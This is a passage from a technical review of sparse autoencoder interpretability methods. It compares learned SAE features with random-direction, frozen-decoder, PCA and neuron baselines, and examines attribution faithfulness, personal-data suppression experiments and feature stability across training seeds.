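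A positive control, meaning a direction that ought to matter, helps interpret such results. In preliminary experiments in 2026 on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, researchers made one by subtracting the average activation of thirty English prompts from that of thirty matching Mandarin prompts. Turning an activation slightly toward this contrastive direction was enough to change the activations in the model's later layers. Activations had to be turned much further toward SAE directions to produce the same response, and SAE directions mostly behaved like differences between random activations. The experiment can therefore detect at least some directions that matter. But switching languages may involve many features, so a single SAE feature may be too narrow for a fair comparison.

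### Suppressing personal data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, used random directions to check whether SAE features can stop a language model from revealing personal data. They fine-tuned three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes that contained four types of data (names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses). They studied each type at three layers per model, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they used ten examples to find the feature that most reduced the log-probability of the true data when suppressed, then tested it on 50 others.

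The edit subtracts twice the feature's contribution from the activation:

x′ = x − 2f_k d_k.

The edit therefore reverses the feature's contribution, from f_k d_k to −f_k d_k, instead of just removing it. The control keeps the size of the edit at every token but replaces the feature's direction with an isotropic random one.

By log-probability alone, 17 of the 36 edits seemed to work. Lee and colleagues then also required the true data to drop in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the feature's effect to be at least five times that of the random direction on both measures. Only one edit passed. Lowering the required ratio from five to two raised the number to three.

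They also tried 20 other directions from the same SAE, because an isotropic direction is nearly at right angles to the directions in which activations vary. The table shows three cases, all involving names. More negative numbers mean stronger suppression.

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Isotropic direction | Dictionary directions with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |
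| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |

In layer 8 of Llama, the feature had more than twice the effect of the isotropic direction but a smaller effect than most of the other dictionary directions, so the isotropic control alone would have been misleading. The feature in layer 16 had the smallest effect of the three but was the only one with a larger effect than both of its controls. Suppressing it changed the model's accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one point. The Gemma edit and another edit that failed the criteria lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points, so they may have hidden the names mostly by damaging the model.

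This experiment tests what a feature does, but not how accurate attribution scores are. Lee and colleagues chose features by their measured effects, and a gradient method could have predicted all those effects even though the features would be no more specific to names. The dictionary control also pushes the activation along directions whose features may be inactive. Attribution based on feature strengths gives an inactive feature a score of zero, even if pushing hard along its direction would disrupt the output.

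In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues chose features by how often they were active just before the personal data, and reported that 146 of 150 were indistinguishable from random directions. Their measure makes this result almost inevitable when the effects are small. It uses the difference between the log-probability of the original data in a text that contains it and in a text with a substitute. The measure is the difference that remains after switching off the feature, divided by the difference that remains after a random edit. If neither edit changes the difference much, this ratio is close to 1.

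Suppose the difference is 3.56, switching off the feature removes 0.1 of it, and the random edit removes 0.01. Switching off the feature has ten times the effect, but the ratio of the remaining differences is 3.46/3.55, or 0.97. Lee and colleagues count any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random and the rest of the SAE is trained. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which activations trigger each feature stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at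 0.8 or above.

They report that these baselines match trained SAEs on four measures. The baseline and trained SAE scores were 0.79 and 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all four scores, because the probing score comes from a frozen decoder and the other three come from the soft-frozen one.

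The table shows their results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active features per token. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE explains. Sparse probing measures how accurately one feature, or a group of five, predicts a property such as sentiment.

| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
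|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a soft-frozen direction with a feature far more closely than chance would.

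Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has essentially no chance of containing a direction with a cosine of 0.8 or more to a given true feature, but this doesn't rule out weaker alignment. Even when each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can have a cosine of 0.31 with a learned one. Reconstruction fell only to 0.69 under this tighter limit, compared with 0.43 for isotropic directions that couldn't move at all.

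Even 0.43 may seem high for random directions, but a rough calculation shows how they can achieve it. These SAEs have 73,728 features. Among that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 160 that align best with a given activation have an average cosine of about 0.066. Suppose we add up those 160 directions, each multiplied by its cosine. Let S be the sum of the squared cosines, which is about 0.69. The result has length S along the activation and, because the remaining parts are random, about √S at right angles to it. With the best scaling, it therefore rebuilds

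S² / (S² + S) = S / (1 + S) ≈ 0.41

of the activation's squared length. A large dictionary and a good choice of features are enough to get this far, even if the directions have nothing to do with the data.

Conversely, an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7–9%, mostly the ones that appeared most often.

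To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples, then measured how well another copy of the model could use the description to predict which texts activate the feature. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trainable, so its high score isn't surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

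Sparse probing is also a weak test of learned directions. It picks the most predictive of 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some features will predict a given property by chance.

Causal editing is more informative, at least in this layer. The test might replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and leaving others unchanged. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5, with 0 for the first part and 1 for the second.

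The frozen decoders scored 0.55 and 0.56, only a little better than doing nothing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps there are not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

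The frozen-decoder experiments didn't include attributions, but a frozen random decoder would be a better control for Šula's patch scores than a shuffled one, because the encoder learns to fit the random directions. The SAE with the frozen decoder would still need to reconstruct activations as well as the fully trained SAE does. Otherwise, its heatmaps could be worse because of the poorer reconstruction rather than the random directions.

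Korznikov and colleagues also looked at SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 from the Prisma toolkit, which supplied Šula's ImageNet SAEs. They compared images that activated trained features with images that activated features of random SAEs. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 corresponded more clearly to single concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison was visual and unscored, but it is another reason to be cautious about the feature names in Šula's case studies.

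### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) left the SAE alone and randomized the language model. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings
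- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens activated them. The descriptions worked about as well for randomized models as for trained ones, and much better than for the version that received noise. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for randomized and trained models.

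A sparse structure in the input can explain this. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can be trained to find the new directions. Text has this sparse structure before any training because each token has its own embedding. The structure disappears if a token gets a new random embedding each time it appears. Heap and colleagues found in toy models that random networks may also strengthen sparse structure or even create it, but they leave open which explanation matters more.

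One measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated it on the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Features from randomized models tended to respond to a single token or a few. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Decoder geometry may also separate the two, since Borobia and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model had almost as little cross-talk as random directions.

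These experiments affect how we should interpret attributions, although they don't test them. Suppose an attribution gives a high score to a feature for the word "Paris". A similar feature might exist in an untrained network, so the feature's clear meaning isn't evidence that the trained network uses it. That evidence has to come from the gradient or, better, from changing the feature and measuring the output.

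### Two tests that favour learned features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, permuted features in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They drew one random permutation for each SAE and used it for every input. As in Šula's shuffle, each active feature's strength kept its value but multiplied a different feature's direction. They then replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in the model's loss. This change was substantially larger with permuted features in all three models.

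This result supports the objection that shuffling removes more than meaning. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a learned dictionary could be just as sensitive to permutation even if nobody could interpret it. An SAE with a frozen random decoder should also fail under permutation, because its encoder learns to match each strength to a particular random direction. Permutation therefore tests whether the encoder and decoder match, but not whether learned directions are better than random ones.

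*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng et al., 2026) compares learned features with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. The task is to match items between systems that describe the same things differently. For example, a theorem written for the proof assistant Lean 4 may also exist in Metamath, where it looks completely different. Yang and colleagues ran each item through Gemma-2-9B, encoded the activations with an SAE of 131,072 features, and matched it to the item in the other system with the most similar feature strengths.

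They gave rare features more weight. If a feature was active on n of N items, they multiplied its strength by log(N/(1 + n)), or by zero if that was negative. With 1,000 items, a feature active on nine gets a weight of about 4.6, while one active on all of them gets zero.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for five of their tasks. An item scores 1 if its correct match comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The raw activations column shows results without a dictionary.

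| Task | Raw activations | Random dictionary, weighted | Learned features, unweighted | Learned features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

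With the same weighting, learned features beat the random dictionary on every task, often by a wide margin. The random dictionary did worse than raw activations on every task, so width and sparsity alone don't help. But without the weighting, learned features usually did worse than raw activations, and sometimes worse than the weighted random dictionary. A likely reason is that rarity is informative only if a feature responds to something specific. A rare learned feature might respond to railway stations, while a rare random feature responds to an arbitrary mixture of things.

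This is good evidence that learned features carry information that equally sparse random features don't. It is weaker evidence about attribution, because the matching uses only the feature strengths, which come from the encoder. Projecting a gradient uses the decoder's directions, and replacing those with random ones would not change the matches that Yang and colleagues' method finds.

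## Is the gain due to sparsity, conditioning, reconstruction or learned meaning?

A dictionary could improve an attribution even if its features meant nothing, by being sparse, stretching some directions more than others, discarding directions the data rarely use, or removing the average activation. In language models, the network's own neurons can do about as well as SAE features, so a separately trained dictionary isn't always necessary. It is much less clear how much of the gain in image heatmaps comes from what the features mean.

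Šula's patch score for heatmaps is g·Df, so two dictionaries that rebuild an activation identically give it the same score, whatever their features represent. Apart from any normalization, a gain over gradient times activation must come from leaving out the decoder's offset and the reconstruction error, e. To test whether the missing g·e was noise or signal, we can remove e from the activation and compare the measured change in the output with the change that g·e predicts.

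### Centring

Every activation is the sum of the average activation, x̄, and a deviation from it, so

g·x = g·x̄ + g·(x − x̄).

The first term depends on the patch's gradient but not on its activation. Leaving out an SAE's decoder offset can remove much of this term.

Suppose the average activation is (10, 0) and two patches both have the activation (10.5, 1), but their gradients are (0.3, 1) and (−0.2, 1). Gradient times activation gives scores of 4.15 and −1.1. The centred version, which subtracts the average from the activation first, gives 1.15 and 0.9. The average therefore accounts for 5 of the 5.25 points separating the uncentred scores.

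If centring explains the gain, g·(x − x̄), which needs no dictionary, should do as well as the SAE score. Šula's normalization step subtracts the image's median score from every patch, which is not equivalent to centring because g·x̄ varies from patch to patch with the gradient.

Centring may also suit the test better. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero, while the centred score estimates the effect of replacing it with the average. Šula's evaluation replaces patches with the image's mean value, which is arguably closer to what the centred score estimates.

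In experiments with paired prompts, centring can't explain any of the gain, because attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, and the average cancels out. Marks and colleagues used such pairs for their agreement circuits, so their feature circuits must be smaller than their neuron circuits for some other reason.

### Reconstruction

Training barely constrains the gradient in directions where activations hardly vary, so a reconstruction that drops those directions might remove arbitrary gradient components from the attribution score.

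Principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs activations without learning any concepts. It finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and keeps the first r. If P_r is the projection onto those directions, the score is g·P_r(x − x̄). If the gain comes from reconstruction, PCA should do as well as an SAE that explains the same share of the variance. The gain should also shrink toward that of centring alone as the reconstruction error approaches zero, because less is discarded.

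Daniel's results in GPT-2 small count against this explanation, since SAE errors there generally affected the output about as much as other variation of the same size. There is also evidence that a better reconstruction doesn't necessarily preserve more of what the model uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, relatives of the SAE that use sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They compared these with a simpler replacement for each MLP layer, which kept only the most active neurons and passed the result through one trained linear map. Across several models, the simpler replacement explained less of the variance in the MLP outputs than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones.

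The comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map's training loss included a term for matching the original predictions. Without the map, pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B did worse than transcoders on both measures. Still, the experiment shows that one replacement can reconstruct less of an activation than another yet preserve more of the model's behaviour.

### Conditioning

Conditioning matters most when a method rebuilds the gradient as DDᵀg, which amplifies the directions where the dictionary D has many features. Very different dictionaries can have the same DDᵀ, and they then rebuild every gradient identically. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) used earlier turn the gradient (1, 2) into (2.32, 3.76). The two perpendicular directions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.85, 1.13) have the same DDᵀ, apart from rounding, so they give the same result.

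If a method uses the whole dictionary to rebuild the gradient, the meaning of individual features can matter only through its effect on DDᵀ. Random directions drawn with a matching covariance should therefore reproduce nearly all of any gain. A dictionary whose directions cover the space perfectly evenly only rescales the gradient, so it should give no gain. Šula's score doesn't rebuild the gradient, so multiplying by DDᵀ can't explain its results.

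Uneven scaling could also affect attributions indirectly, by changing which features an SAE learns. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this near a network's readout, the final linear map from activations to output scores. The readout amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared output error as an equal error in the second. An SAE trained on the output scores therefore concentrates on the first direction.

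The experiment used artificial activations, each combining two of 16 known directions in eight dimensions, and scaled them with condition numbers from 1 to 100. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between each known direction and the learned direction that best matches it.

| Condition number | Recovery, trained on scaled data | Recovery, scaling removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
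| 3 | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.633 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.506 | 0.913 |

The right-hand column is constant because removing the scaling restores the original data exactly. In another experiment at condition number 100, undoing the scaling only in the training loss raised recovery from 0.484 to 0.628, while undoing it completely raised recovery to 0.818. Scaling therefore affects more than how much each error counts in the loss, since the encoder also receives scaled inputs.

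But a high condition number isn't always harmful. The experiment above assumes that the true directions are sparse before the readout scales them. When Xiao and Wilson made them sparse after scaling instead, removing the scaling lowered recovery from 0.836 to 0.482. In the matching experiment, where the directions were sparse before scaling, removing the scaling raised recovery from 0.503 to 0.836. Both experiments used a condition number of 100, so we can't tell from that number alone whether a more even scaling would help.

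The synthetic results only partly hold in real models. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the readouts of three small language models, with condition numbers of 14.4, 22.6 and 79.4. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity, removing the scaling helped the SAEs reconstruct the unscaled activations, raising explained variance by 0.005 to 0.097. In 17 of the 18, it made them worse at reconstructing the output scores. The advantage over ordinary SAEs, which train on the activations themselves, was at most 0.012. Šula's SAEs also train on the activations, so the readout doesn't distort their training.

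The ranking of methods changed too. Whitening, which evens out the variance of the data instead of the readout's scaling, was better at activating the correct features in 34 of 36 synthetic comparisons, but it was worse at reconstructing the three language models' readouts in all 18 settings.

Xiao and Wilson's results support the general claim that scaling influences which directions an SAE finds. They don't show that conditioning improves attributions, because Xiao and Wilson didn't test attribution and the condition number they varied belongs to the readout, not the dictionary.

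### Sparsity

A score that adds up thousands of weak terms can accumulate a lot of error. Suppose an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, 20 of which contribute 0.5 each to a score, for a total of 10. If every neuron's term has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the full sum has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Keeping only the 20 strong terms reduces it to about 0.45.

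This calculation assumes that the weak terms contribute little real signal. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, November 2026) tested a similar assumption in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the weak activations matter so little together, a large sum of gradient terms from them would be mostly error.

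Other models are less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 model has 21,504 neurons per layer, so it kept about 4,600 in each, while SAEs typically use tens or hundreds of features at a time.

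If sparsity explains the gain, a random dictionary with the same number of active features should produce the same gain, provided it reconstructs equally well. The gain should also shrink as more features become active. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the X-ray results in Šula's workshop paper, where the SAEs had more active features on average than the activations had dimensions.

A gradient can also pick out a few important terms from a dense set. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, ranked neurons by their gradient times the difference in their activation between two prompts. Changing the top 100 shifted the difference between two output scores by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The control is weak, because random neurons probably differed little between the prompts or had small gradients. But the selection worked without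 a sparse dictionary, so one isn't necessary for finding influential units.

### Circuits made of neurons

The remaining explanation is that SAE features match the units the network computes with. If so, they should beat random directions that are equally sparse and reconstruct equally well. The network's own neurons should also do well, because the network certainly computes with them.

Marks and colleagues seemed to have found the opposite, since their neuron circuits were many times larger than their feature circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that they measured neurons in the wrong place. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations, h, by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. It then mixes them into an output:

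m = W_down h.

Marks and colleagues' baseline included the entries of m, each a mixture of all the neurons. Nothing in the architecture makes one entry of m a natural unit, whereas the nonlinear function acts on each entry of h separately.

The paper repeated the subject-verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs per task. With Integrated Gradients, using h instead of m made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar performance and closed much of the gap with SAE features.

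The second change was to replace Integrated Gradients with RelP, the corrected backward pass. With RelP, keeping only about 200 neurons almost fully preserved the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing only those neurons almost fully destroyed it. This closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved those SAEs' results slightly and didn't improve those of SAEs trained on the residual stream. The SAE circuits could include error terms, so the neurons didn't catch up just because the SAEs were missing information.

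The first change had a similar effect in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the 2B model, circuits built from neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, and SAEs with 65,000 features did about as well as SAEs with 16,000.

RelP isn't better for every kind of unit. On a benchmark of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it did no better than attribution patching with a plain gradient. The paper measured how far circuits of different sizes fell short of or overshot the full model's performance, so lower scores are better. Both methods averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of Integrated Gradients and 0.74 for random scores.

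These results show that much of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from a poor choice of baseline and attribution method. They don't show that neuron scores are more accurate, since circuit size doesn't measure accuracy. The main comparison covers only subject-verb agreement. Neurons exist only inside MLP layers, so they can't directly replace features of the residual stream, which also carries information from attention.

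### Features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many learned features that closely matched a single neuron in both encoder and decoder directions. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these neuron features made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

The neuron features also accounted for nearly all the similarity between the transcoders' derivatives and the model's. An MLP layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and a backward pass multiplies the gradient by this matrix at every MLP layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The similarity was about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features.

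This result is a reason for caution about attributions that send gradients through a transcoder. A poor match of this kind doesn't affect the gradients in Šula's method or ordinary SAE attributions, because both use the model's own backward pass. The result also suggests that features are most useful for describing derivatives when they match the network's own units.

But features can be meaningful to people without matching those units. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated each one most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons. Transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection also beat pruned neurons on the share of influence on an output that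 runs through identified units rather than error terms.

In some TopK transcoders, the features that don't match neurons stayed partly aligned with their random starting directions. The median cosine similarity between their initial and final encoder directions was 0.48, compared with close to zero for features that match neurons. Some of what looks like learned structure may therefore be left over from initialization. But the pattern depends on the training method. In another type of transcoder, most features in use moved far from where they started.

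Researchers also dispute how meaningful neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron might have several meanings across a dataset but only one on a given input. Its meaning on that input matters more for explaining a single prediction.

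### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair comparison would keep the model, the layer and the gradient fixed and change only the method of rebuilding the activation. The output m of an MLP layer in a vision transformer would suit this comparison because the neurons already form a dictionary there, with the columns of W_down as directions and the entries of h as strengths. All the other methods can rebuild the same m.

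The seven versions are:

- **Raw:** the full output, m.
- **Centred:** m minus its average.
- **PCA:** the first r principal components of the centred output.
- **Neurons:** the k neurons with the largest activations.
- **Random sparse:** k directions per patch, chosen from a random dictionary whose DDᵀ matches the trained SAE's.
- **Frozen decoder:** an SAE with a trained encoder and isotropic random directions, also with k active features.
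- **Trained SAE:** an ordinary SAE with k active features.

Every version except the first subtracts the average, so centring can't give any of the others an advantage.

Reconstruction is harder to match, because Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders reconstructed activations much less accurately than fully trained SAEs with the same L0. Researchers could train SAEs of several widths and compare each sparse version with a trained SAE that has the same L0 and about the same reconstruction. PCA has no comparable L0, so they would match it on reconstruction alone. The model fixes the neurons' spectrum, so they can measure it but not match it.

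For each version, the researchers would compute one heatmap from the gradient and the rebuilt activation, and a second with the gradient rebuilt as DDᵀg, where conditioning should matter. They would tune any settings separately for each version, because Šula's choice of settings favoured the real features. They would use random scores to check how well each faithfulness measure can detect a useful map.

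Heatmaps alone aren't enough to test whether individual features are good explanations. The researchers would also need to compare the predicted and measured effects of small, equal-sized edits along active features, active neurons and random directions.

The table shows, for each explanation, which versions should improve on the raw score if that explanation alone is correct. The conditioning column applies to the rebuilt gradient. An asterisk marks a prediction that agrees with the published circuit results in language models.

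| Version | Centring | Reconstruction | Conditioning | Sparsity | Learned meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Centred | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| PCA | Gain | Gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Neurons | Gain | Gain | Depends on spectrum | Gain* | Gain* |
| Random sparse | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Frozen decoder | Gain | Gain | No gain | Gain | No gain |
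| Trained SAE | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain* | Gain* |

Either sparsity or learned meaning could explain the circuit results, because neurons are sparse in the relevant tasks and are also the units the network computes with. The random sparse and frozen-decoder versions would distinguish these explanations. If conditioning explains the gain, PCA should help too, because it removes the low-variance directions that an uneven dictionary weakens in the gradient.

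More than one explanation could be partly right, so the size of each gain matters. Suppose the trained SAE raises Faithfulness Correlation by 0.10 over the raw score, centring alone by 0.06, and PCA and the frozen decoder by 0.08 each. Centring would then account for more than half the gain, and at most 0.02 could be due to learned meaning.

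## Does the dictionary add unreliability of its own?

Projecting a gradient onto features makes the attribution depend on a second trained network, the SAE. A fixed model's gradient on a given input is the same every time, however scattered it looks, but training an SAE with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Retraining the SAE can change the scores of individual features a lot, though the summed score for a patch or token should change much less.

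### How many features survive retraining

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

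Two SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some features that failed to reappear had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description was 86.5% accurate at picking out the texts that activated the feature. Its closest match in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

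Even a shared feature can get a different attribution after retraining, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between the old and new directions. For example, if retraining changes the feature's direction from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.71) and the gradient is (1, −1), the derivative along the feature falls from 1 to about −0.01.

The amount of variation depends on the SAE's design. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition that compares only decoder directions. It calls a feature stable if at least 95% of the other training runs contain a match with a cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. The table shows results for four designs, each with 16,384 features, in layer 7 of GPT-2.

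| SAE design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that reconstructed best were the least stable. With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK features fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

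An SAE can also reconstruct well with much less training data than its features need to stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the larger run, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. The SAE that Mamalakis and colleagues used for their stability tests was trained on only 200,000 tokens, so its features may have depended heavily on the seed.

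The unstable features seem to matter less to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues left features out of the reconstruction, omitting unstable ones harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than omitting a quarter as many stable ones. High attribution scores may therefore fall mostly on stable features, but the experiment didn't include attributions.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the quality of feature descriptions did not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

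### Whether matched features have the same effect

Attribution scores are supposed to predict what happens when a feature is removed, so it is more informative to compare the effects of matched features than their directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature at one layer and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ. Removing the matching feature from another seed's SAE instead gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

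Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

where the sums run over the test images. In other words, the difference between the two effects could be at most half as long as the first effect. Each setting had five SAEs.

| Encoder and layer | Active features per patch | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
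| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Fewer pairs passed in settings with more active features, although those settings also differ in other ways. No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. This is a weak control, because a random direction is very unlikely to point the same way as a particular learned one.

Similar directions weren't enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. Li could predict the results better from what each feature adds to the activations, f_k d_k. The relative squared difference between two features' contributions is

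1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across all patches, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those strengths. Two features with r = 1 and c = ρ = 0.9 look like a close match, but the formula gives 0.38, well above 0.25. Using 0.25 as the cutoff for this quantity predicted the wrong result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

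A feature's weighted reading is g·(f_k d_k), so it depends on the feature's activation f_k as well as its direction d_k. Two SAEs can therefore contain the same direction and still give it different scores if their encoders activate it on different patches.

### Fifteen dictionaries for an astronomical model

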